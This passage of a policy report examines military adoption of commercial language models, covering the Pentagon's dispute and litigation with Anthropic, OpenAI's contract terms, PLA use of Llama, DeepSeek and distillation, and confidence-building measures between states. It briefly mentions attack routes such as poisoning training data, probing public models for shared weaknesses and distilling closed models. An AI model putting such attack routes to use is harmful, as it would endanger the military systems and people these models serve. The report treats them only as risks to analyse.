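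Thirty days is little time for testing. At the 1-in-1,000 standard, testing one use takes about 3,000 trials. At ten minutes each, these would occupy three analysts for the whole month, and testing twenty uses would occupy nearly sixty. That leaves no time to fix any faults they find. The target is easier to defend for office work, where an old model also has drawbacks and where the public will have found some of a new model's faults by the time the military receives it.

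The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board was to meet monthly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not statute, so the board could in principle waive some of its tests. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would put the directive's review process into law, so the board could not waive it.

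Defense One (2026) also lists "responsible AI" as one of the blockers. The memo addresses it separately, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". There, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

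This language is compatible with the Political Declaration's call for "explicit, well-defined uses", because the department can sign an open-ended contract and still define each use internally before it starts. But the contract then does not specify what the model is for, and the company has no say when the purpose changes.

### What Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic's usage policy became the test case. The company was willing to support most military work but refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

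Amodei thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and did not think the law ruled it out. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

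The Pentagon answered that Anthropic should allow use for "all lawful purposes". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this "a simple, commonsense request" (quoted in Common Dreams) and said that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. In a later statement carried by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

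Each side has a point. Somebody has to decide whether a weapon counts as "fully" autonomous or surveillance as "mass", and a supplier that does so during an operation comes close to having a say in the operation. But legal limits alone give no protection where the law is out of date, which was Amodei's worry about purchased data.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed largely over who should have the final say on uses that neither side described as imminent. They were closer on what the Pentagon should actually do. OpenAI, which was negotiating with the department at the same time, reported that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use its models for it. Anthropic had found no sign that its two exceptions were slowing the military down.

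### The designation and the lawsuits

By late February the Pentagon had threatened to end the partnership, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger but Claude as essential. They are perhaps less contradictory than he suggested, since a supplier's ability to refuse poses the most danger to the Pentagon when its product is essential.

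On Thursday 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. According to Fortune (2026), he said the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. On Friday, the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to switch to another provider. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he also told military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

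The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted it as barring contractors from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts but allowing them to keep using it for everything else. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose them in the middle of a war. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the government more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

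The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic in the first case, finding that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She permanently blocked the challenged measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In her view, the government may reject a supplier's terms as any customer may, but it may not use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for them.

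On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic in the second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling leaves the restrictions on Claude in Pentagon work in place, regardless of the outcome in California.

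On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

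Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that Maven had moved months before. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story, reported in early October, more than a month after Hegseth's six-month period ended, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Michael admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. He now wanted several, and said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

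### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. The first two are roughly the uses Anthropic had refused. But the contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

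| Subject | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI has published | What the Pentagon announced for all eight companies in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Nothing specific |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Nothing specific |
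| Checks by the company | Not part of the public dispute | The company's own safety systems and security-cleared staff | Nothing specific |

The surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company added wording that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought on the open market, the example Amodei had used. The Pentagon thus gave OpenAI a written limit on the practice it had been fighting Anthropic over. However, the new clause covers only "intentional" surveillance and begins with "consistent with applicable laws".

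The weapons clause is weaker. OpenAI's published terms bar its system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where the law or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. A future policy that required less human control would therefore seem to permit more. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing. However, the published wording cites the January 2023 directive only in a sentence on testing, and the sentence on human control refers to department policy without a date. Lawyers could disagree about whether later policies apply, and the question may need settling because Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June.

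OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone, and OpenAI believes a fully autonomous weapon would need it to run on the device. OpenAI also keeps control of its safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. These controls would make it hard to put the model inside a missile that has to work without a data link, but they would do little to keep it out of target selection at a headquarters, which has a good connection and where an officer still approves each strike.

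OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks it. But the June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling military systems, or from changing them without approval, which could limit OpenAI's power to withdraw the model and perhaps to update the classifiers. It is sensible to protect an army at war from sudden changes by suppliers, but the rule also restricts how suppliers can enforce their own terms.

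The public knows little about Google's and SpaceX's contracts beyond the phrase in the May announcement. A company may have negotiated limits that outsiders haven't seen, or it may have negotiated none.

### Procurement as a route to developers

Unlike the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents, a contract places duties on the developer that a court can enforce. It takes effect when the military adopts a model, but it can require the company to hand over records from before that point and to give notice of later updates.

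| Contract term | American example | Effect for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training and testing | None in the wording OpenAI has published | It could audit the company's data and methods |
| Testing before use | OpenAI's contract calls for it where AI goes into autonomous or semi-autonomous systems | It would have to test the model for targeting, if the tool counts as part of such a system |
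| Approval of updates | The June memorandum orders it | It could keep the old version until it had tested the new one |
| Fast delivery | Hegseth's 30-day target | It would have the latest model but less time to test it |
| A new agreement for a new user | OpenAI's services to intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need one | With "task" in place of "user", somebody would have to sign before targeting began |

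The last of these terms, "any lawful use," could matter more than it seems to. If the contract covered only summaries, the ministry would have to amend it before using the model for targeting. That dated, signed amendment would give lawyers, testers and senior officials an obvious opportunity to step in. "Any lawful use" language removes that opportunity because the contract covers every lawful task from the first day.

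A group of states could build on this by promising to buy general-purpose models only from developers that supply test records, let the ministry's staff test the model, and give notice of changes. The promise would cover only military purchases, but it would influence companies that never signed it. It might even affect training, since a developer that hoped to sell to ministries would have a reason to keep good records of its data from the start, before it had any military customer.

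The American case suggests both the strength and the limits of this pressure. The Pentagon asked for speed and freedom of use, and within four months of Hegseth's memo, eight companies were on its classified networks under wording close to his. It could presumably have asked for training records too. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, although its contract was worth up to $200 million. By Amodei's account, it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A ministry with a smaller budget would have less to offer and could not threaten a company's business with hundreds of other contractors.

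Most ministries also cannot count on civilian regulators to get the records for them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. Civilian rules may still force a developer to document a model it also sells to the public, but a European ministry that wants evidence about military use will have to negotiate for it. Ministries would negotiate more successfully if several bought together on the same terms.

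### Whether a usage policy can reassure a rival

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements might seem to serve as confidence-building measures. If a developer forbids the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons and can check what customers do, a rival government might conclude that the American military is not using that model to run such weapons. The developer also has a reputation to protect, and its staff might object or talk to the press if the company broke that rule. Anthropic's refusal was more convincing than an ordinary statement of principle because the company lost a contract and faced a long legal fight over it.

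The first problem is the content of the policies, which protect Americans from surveillance by their own government. That does not concern officials in Beijing. Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and Claude was already in use for operational planning and cyber operations. He described the purpose of this work as helping democracies "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". A Chinese planner who fully believed Anthropic's policy would still conclude that Claude might be helping to plan a campaign against China, as long as a person stayed involved in the decision to fire.

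Each company's policies also restrict only its own model, and the Pentagon can switch to another. When Anthropic said no, the Pentagon moved its classified work to other suppliers in about seven months. A rival country that relied on Anthropic's limits in January would have had no assurance from them by October. Hegseth wants systems whose parts are easy to replace, and Michael wants several models at once, so the next change of supplier should be faster.

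Compliance is even harder to check. OpenAI believes that its cloud arrangement lets it verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines, and it may well be right about requests that pass through its own systems. A rival government has no such access and would have to trust an American company's private assessment of secret work for the American government. The company would probably not be free to publish what it found. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, pressed the Pentagon on how little it tells the public and even legislators about its use of these tools.

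Rivals mostly see press releases. In June a research centre in Shanghai published Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of the limits of American military AI. The paper starts from the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May and repeats the eight companies' names, the two levels of classified network and the stated aims, such as to "augment warfighter decision-making". A careful reader can learn from these details that commercial models are now part of classified American work, but not which model does what.

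Foreign governments probably learned more from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than from any usage policy. They learned that Claude was used in Maven and in the Iran war, that the Pentagon had depended on a single model, and that it would not accept a supplier's veto. But this information came out unintentionally, and they cannot count on another such dispute whenever they are worried. A CBM is useful partly because it provides information on a schedule, from someone authorized to give it.

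The Pentagon's view that limits should come from the state has some merit here. The 1972 naval agreement worked because two governments took responsibility for their own ships, and a rival would rather have a promise from the government that commands the forces than from its software supplier. American law and the autonomous weapons directive are also public, whereas most contracts are not, so if the standard is "any lawful use", a foreign reader can look up at least part of what is lawful. But the law barely covers the uses a rival fears, and the government can rewrite its own policies without consulting anyone abroad.

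A company's limits would carry more weight if the government adopted them. The United States could announce, for example, that its contracts for general-purpose models require new testing and a signed amendment before a model is used for targeting, and publish the standard clause without naming any supplier or system. Hegseth's memo shows that a government can publish contract language when it wants to. Publishing the clause would tell other states what procedure to expect and give them grounds to complain if it disappeared, but they still could not check whether officials followed it in a particular case. Advance notice of changes to the clause would also be worth asking for, since OpenAI's original surveillance terms were changed after three days.

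## The Chinese military's use of commercial AI models

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon needed a service that only Anthropic could provide. A military doesn't need the developer's consent to use an open-weight model, because the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, and anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Much of what outsiders know about the use of language models by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, concerns open-weight models, at first American and more recently Chinese.

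### ChatBIT and Meta's licence

In 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), a Reuters story, reports that the researchers built it on Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade using it for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

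The evidence that ChatBIT worked well is thin. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that the researchers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another descendant of Llama, on two standard scores, BLEU and ROUGE. These scores measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text, so a high score doesn't establish that an answer is true. ChatBIT also correctly described a US Army laboratory that Vicuna got wrong, but a model fine-tuned on military material should do better on that kind of question. Press reports that ChatBIT beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4 are based on an estimate of Vicuna's general ability.

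Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised and said that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train a model originally. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but she was probably right about ChatBIT's quality. The small number also shows how little data a military needs to adapt a model that someone else has trained. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to Reuters, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

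Other defence researchers used Llama 2 in simulations. A team at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the score on the team's own performance measure by about 25 to 31%. Researchers under Norinco, a state arms maker, studied using the model to make simulated troops behave more realistically.

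Closed models offer limited protection, because researchers can copy some of their abilities through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also a Reuters story, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters added about two dozen military cases. In one case, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material but still had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military code. It then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks.

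Not all of the 80 documents involve American models. Distillation is a common technique, and some of the papers describe using it to shrink an image-recognition model to fit on a drone. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. OpenAI did not respond. Beijing rejects American complaints about distillation as "hegemonism" and says US firms distill models too.

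### What the purchasing notices ask for

Research papers describe what scientists have tried, so analysts use the PLA's public requests for bids to learn what military units want to buy. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

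The 9,000 requests cover robots, virtual-reality systems and data storage as well as language models. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None sought a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to attract commercial firms that have never worked for it. The researchers excluded classified purchases, which they could not see, and did not count requests by task. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so others cannot easily check their interpretation.

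Requests for named commercial models multiplied in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement notices in six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek, a tiny share on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw the study early but could not verify all of the notices. Its own review, carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025), found a dozen tenders that pointed to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models.

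McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives examples from about three years of notices. In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests concerned controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range (a network on which staff practise attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models.

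By 2026 the choice of models had widened. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records from a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. A request in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot) and models from MiniMax, and required all four families to run on an internal network with no internet connection. Another request was for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The committees also cite a cyber-range notice dated 10 July that uses the same phrases as the Anhui notice, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The two notices may belong to a single project, so adding up the examples from different studies could count it twice.

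| Study | Material | Closest it comes to actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung | Research papers on Llama, 2024 | Demonstrations and simulations |
| AsiaOne | More than 80 papers and patents on distillation | A unit processed its own code with GPT-3.5 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests, 2023–2024 | Requests only |
| Jamestown Foundation | Dozens of notices naming DeepSeek, plus military papers, 2025 | Contracts, pilots and use by aircraft designers |
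| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related notices over three years | Requests only |
| IANS, on the House investigation | Notices from October 2024 onwards | Requests, and visits to one developer |

### From tenders to fielded systems

None of these studies identifies a military operation in which the PLA used a commercial language model. The nearest thing to confirmed use is in aeronautical research. In May 2025 a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in such research. The Jamestown Foundation adds that some military pilot projects were under way and that private firms had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools. A contract is stronger evidence of use than a request, but it doesn't show that the product worked or that a unit kept it.

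Some accounts go further. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* describes "early field uses" and cites an autonomous support vehicle that Norinco had shown, but a manufacturer's exhibit doesn't establish that the army has fielded the vehicle. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, although they admit that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. In *Artificial Eyes*, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future judges more cautiously that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Given the number of requests and contracts, some units probably use such models routinely by now, at least for office work and intelligence.

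Experts at a PLA artillery academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese defence researchers said that the tests of DeepSeek used samples too small to support their conclusions.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence, because a contractor can install an open-weight model without asking, and a model on an isolated network sends nothing back to the company that trained it. DeepSeek may therefore not know which units use its models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, may be closer to the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently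 in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not report what anyone discussed.

### Beijing's positions and rules

China submitted a position paper on regulating military applications of AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. The paper urges states, especially large powers, to develop military AI prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage through it, and to avoid damaging strategic stability. It says weapon systems should stay under human control and people should be able to halt them at any time. It also calls on states to classify military AI by risk, avoid using immature technology where the consequences could be serious, and limit the military use of AI data.

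China endorsed the Call to Action on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. In September 2024 He Lei, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of the Academy of Military Science, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare. Cheung treats the PLA's work on Llama as proof that Beijing isn't interested in reducing the risks. The work doesn't prove that, since a government can want both the technology and some limits on it, as the American government did when it wrote the Political Declaration.

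A rival would learn little about a general-purpose model from the 2021 paper. The paper addresses states and concerns military applications, so it places no duty on Alibaba or Moonshot. Its warning about immature technology could matter once a PLA unit adopts their models, and arguably covers a model that assigns targets too aggressively. But the paper provides for no notices or inspections that would let anyone abroad learn whether the unit had heeded the warning.

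No published Chinese rule appears to forbid the military use of a civilian AI model or to require a company to report it. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public. A PLA office with its own copy of Qwen would seem to fall outside them. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. National policy encourages the military use of civilian models through military-civil fusion, a strategy that helps the PLA draw on commercial technology.

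### The GPT dilemma

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, explains why such evidence is hard to interpret. A general-purpose model raises both a country's productivity and its military power. Nearly every government therefore has an innocent reason to want one, and a rival can't conclude that a country building one has military aims.

He builds on two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, distinguishability and integration. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both civilian and military life. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one thing are likely to see others that the host wants to hide. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration is the hardest to monitor, because an inspector needs to see a great deal to tell what it is for and the host has the most to lose by showing it.

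Hickey then asks how distinguishability changes between training and use. Training algorithms rate lowest, and data is little better, though the examples used to fine-tune a model reveal more than the text used to train it initially. A file of 100,000 military dialogues, for instance, would have revealed ChatBIT's military purpose. Models become harder to classify as they become more capable, because planning and analysis are as useful to a shipping firm as to a general staff. The hardware around the finished system is the easiest to classify. He notes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defence system because it could do little against Russian missiles. A more general model might have been less reassuring because it could have learned to track those missiles too.

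Of the inputs needed to train a model, he thinks computing power offers outsiders the best chance, since large data centres are visible and few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips. He expected weapons in the field to use older, sturdier chips than commercial AI does, but thought intelligence and research might use the same ones. Recent procurement suggests this exception is large. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in under seven months, citing their academic status and obscuring their military and intelligence ties.

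Engineers who support a commercial model can also serve military purposes without meaning to. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical support. Nvidia described the relationship as a way to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. Its engineers could have helped DeepSeek in good faith as an ordinary customer and still improved a model that the PLA later asked for.

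Parts of Hickey's 2024 paper are out of date. Hickey wrote that every company producing frontier models was American, which gave some protection because those companies enforced their usage policies. He acknowledged that open-weight models weakened this protection, and they have since spread widely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. An outsider who learned that an unnamed Chinese organisation was running one of them would know almost nothing about what the organisation was using it for.

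### Separate models for the military

If the problem is that soldiers and civilians share a model, one remedy is to give them separate models. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that it may be necessary to insulate military AI, and personal data, from commercial foundation models. They thought the debate about dangerous AI had focused too much on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces were already using AI.

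They make two main arguments. The first is that commercial models learn from huge amounts of personal information, which could help whoever obtains a model to find and target people, and that developers can't reliably prevent this. The second is that commercial models give an enemy new ways to compromise a military system, such as poisoning the training data or studying a public model for weaknesses that the military version shares.

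A model trained separately for a ministry would also solve the audit problem that the Political Declaration leaves open, because the ministry would have the training data. Its use would be easier to define in advance, and a government could identify the model as military and declare it, as it declares a tank.

Few ministries could pay for a frontier model of their own. A ministry that trained a model only on data it had vetted would have far less data, and the model would probably be worse at the broad language tasks officers want it for. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the state, so the PLA would give up its best option by training its own. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept this restriction unless it can verify that the other has done the same.

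A narrower separation is more realistic. The ministry could keep using commercial models for office work and medical records but require purpose-built ones for targeting, where errors kill people and the task is easier to define. Hickey likewise considers limits on weapons platforms more practical than limits on models. Copying a commercial model onto an isolated network, as the PLA proposes in its requests, is a much weaker kind of separation. It protects the military's files from the developer, but the model still has the same training data and flaws as the public version.

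Full separation could also leave a rival knowing less about what the PLA's models can do. Anyone can download Qwen and test it. If the PLA instead trained its own model in secret, Washington would be certain that the model was for military use but would know little about its capabilities, because it could not test the model.

### What a promise would tell the other side

In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. Suppose Beijing had already promised that the PLA would test any AI for each task it was given and retest it when the task changed.

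Washington would learn nothing about the release from the promise, because Moonshot is not part of the PLA. It would have to assess the model's capabilities itself, which it is able to do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a US government institute had already judged a Zhipu model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Open weights also help criminals. The committee describes an attacker who used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

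Testing would not show whether a PLA unit had adopted Kimi or what it used the model for, and the promise would reveal only which checks the unit was supposed to make. The purchasing notices are more informative because some of them name the model and the task, though Beijing never meant them as reassurance. The PLA would give up little by agreeing to keep unclassified notices online, but it might prefer to stop publishing them now that American committees quote them.

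The closest US parallel is Meta's Llama. In November 2024, the month Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta changed its policy to let US agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence, according to RSIS (2025). A Chinese analyst who had treated the licence as a sign of civilian purpose would have had to revise that assessment immediately, although the model had not changed. A similar US promise on testing would have covered the Pentagon's copies of Llama from then on, but not Meta's decision to allow them.

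Beijing would depend on such a promise more than Washington would on a Chinese one, because the leading American models are closed. Chinese researchers can collect answers from these models but can't download them or access the versions on the Pentagon's classified networks. Washington would lose its advantage if Beijing closed off its best models, and the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to them.

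Chinese military researchers and American defence contractors have both adapted Meta's Llama model. A promise from each government would cover its own forces' versions, but not a fault in the original model that both sides' versions might inherit. Meta is best placed to find and explain such a fault, but neither promise would require it to warn anyone.

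## Confidence measures addressed to AI developers

In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures that either governments or developers could carry out. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings that August, with 23 named authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the University of California and several research groups. Other participants stayed anonymous, and none of the authors spoke for an employer. Judging by the listed affiliations, no author was from Google, Meta or a Chinese institution, so the proceedings are better evidence of what some Western developers would offer than of what would reassure the Chinese government.

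The authors argue that companies can share safety findings without helping competitors build stronger models, because safety and performance are separate subjects of research. This argument is only partly convincing, because a test of how well a model can design a toxin measures both its ability and its danger.

### Hotlines and incident reports

During a crisis, one government could use a hotline to ask another whether a person or a machine was behind an alarming act. That is hard to establish when people and software work together. Shoker and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had at first identified the aircraft as military. The commander of another American ship nearby correctly thought it was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgment and did not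 pass on his view.

A rival that called after a similar mistake with a language model would learn what the other government believed had happened, and in the first hours that belief might also be wrong. Someone would also have to answer the call. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher attributed the refusal to Chinese officers worrying most about being blamed for a mistake. The proceedings give developers no role in such calls, although the company that trained the model may be the only one that can explain why it failed. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents.

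Incident sharing is meant for calmer times. Airlines, hospitals and carmakers already exchange accounts of accidents and near misses to help one another avoid them. Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, but they mostly collected press reports. The participants wanted a comparable database for international security, perhaps focused on unusual weaknesses and unexpected model behaviour. A rival using the same model could learn from the database which failures to look for in its own copy.

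The participants could not settle what would count as an incident. The discovery that a model can design a chemical weapon might need a different kind of report from a disinformation campaign, which may misuse a model with no unusual abilities. It was also unclear why companies would take part and how they could report accurately without exposing trade secrets or customers' data. Other industries use anonymous reports and trusted third parties, and the paper suggests cybersecurity's emergency response teams as a possible model.

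Suppose the model in the running example summarises a report and drops the word "no" from "no sign of mobilisation". The ministry's analysts might spot the error, and the company might be able to explain it, but the company may never hear of it because the report is classified. An incident database would need a way for the ministry to describe the fault without revealing the report.

### System cards

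A system card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Shoker and colleagues noted that such cards could also build confidence between states, because a foreign government can read about a model's abilities without getting access to the model or enough detail to copy it.

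One proposal was that cards documenting defence models should cover how people work with the model and whether they rely on it too much. This would help outsiders interpret an accident. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon used in Libya, and experts disagreed about whether that was right. A good card might have shown whether the drone could attack without an operator, but not whether it had done so in Libya.

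Many of the cards that existed in 2023 were on code-sharing sites that officials seldom visit, and were hard for non-specialists to read. They were also hard to check, because a card often described the base model before the developer fine-tuned it for release, while outsiders could try only the released version. The authors point out that an adversary might have reasons to exaggerate or understate its base model's abilities, so they wanted to combine cards with joint red-teaming.

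States could also publish their procedures rather than facts about any model. A ministry might name the officials who approve AI purchases, or list the abilities that require extra approval. A rival would then know whom to ask and which abilities the ministry considers dangerous.

### Watermarks, exercises and shared tests

Some of the proposals concern AI-generated content, such as the fake video from March 2022 that showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. Provenance tools attach a record of where a picture, recording or text came from, and watermarks add a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. A rival that received an alarming video could use these tools to check whether it was authentic.

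Paraphrasing a text or compressing an image can remove its watermark. People can also add watermarks to genuine content to discredit it. Some governments prefer material that nobody can trace to them. Without waiting for others, a state could still commit to marking its own diplomatic and security content. This commitment would not affect the ministry's summaries, which no foreign government is supposed to see.

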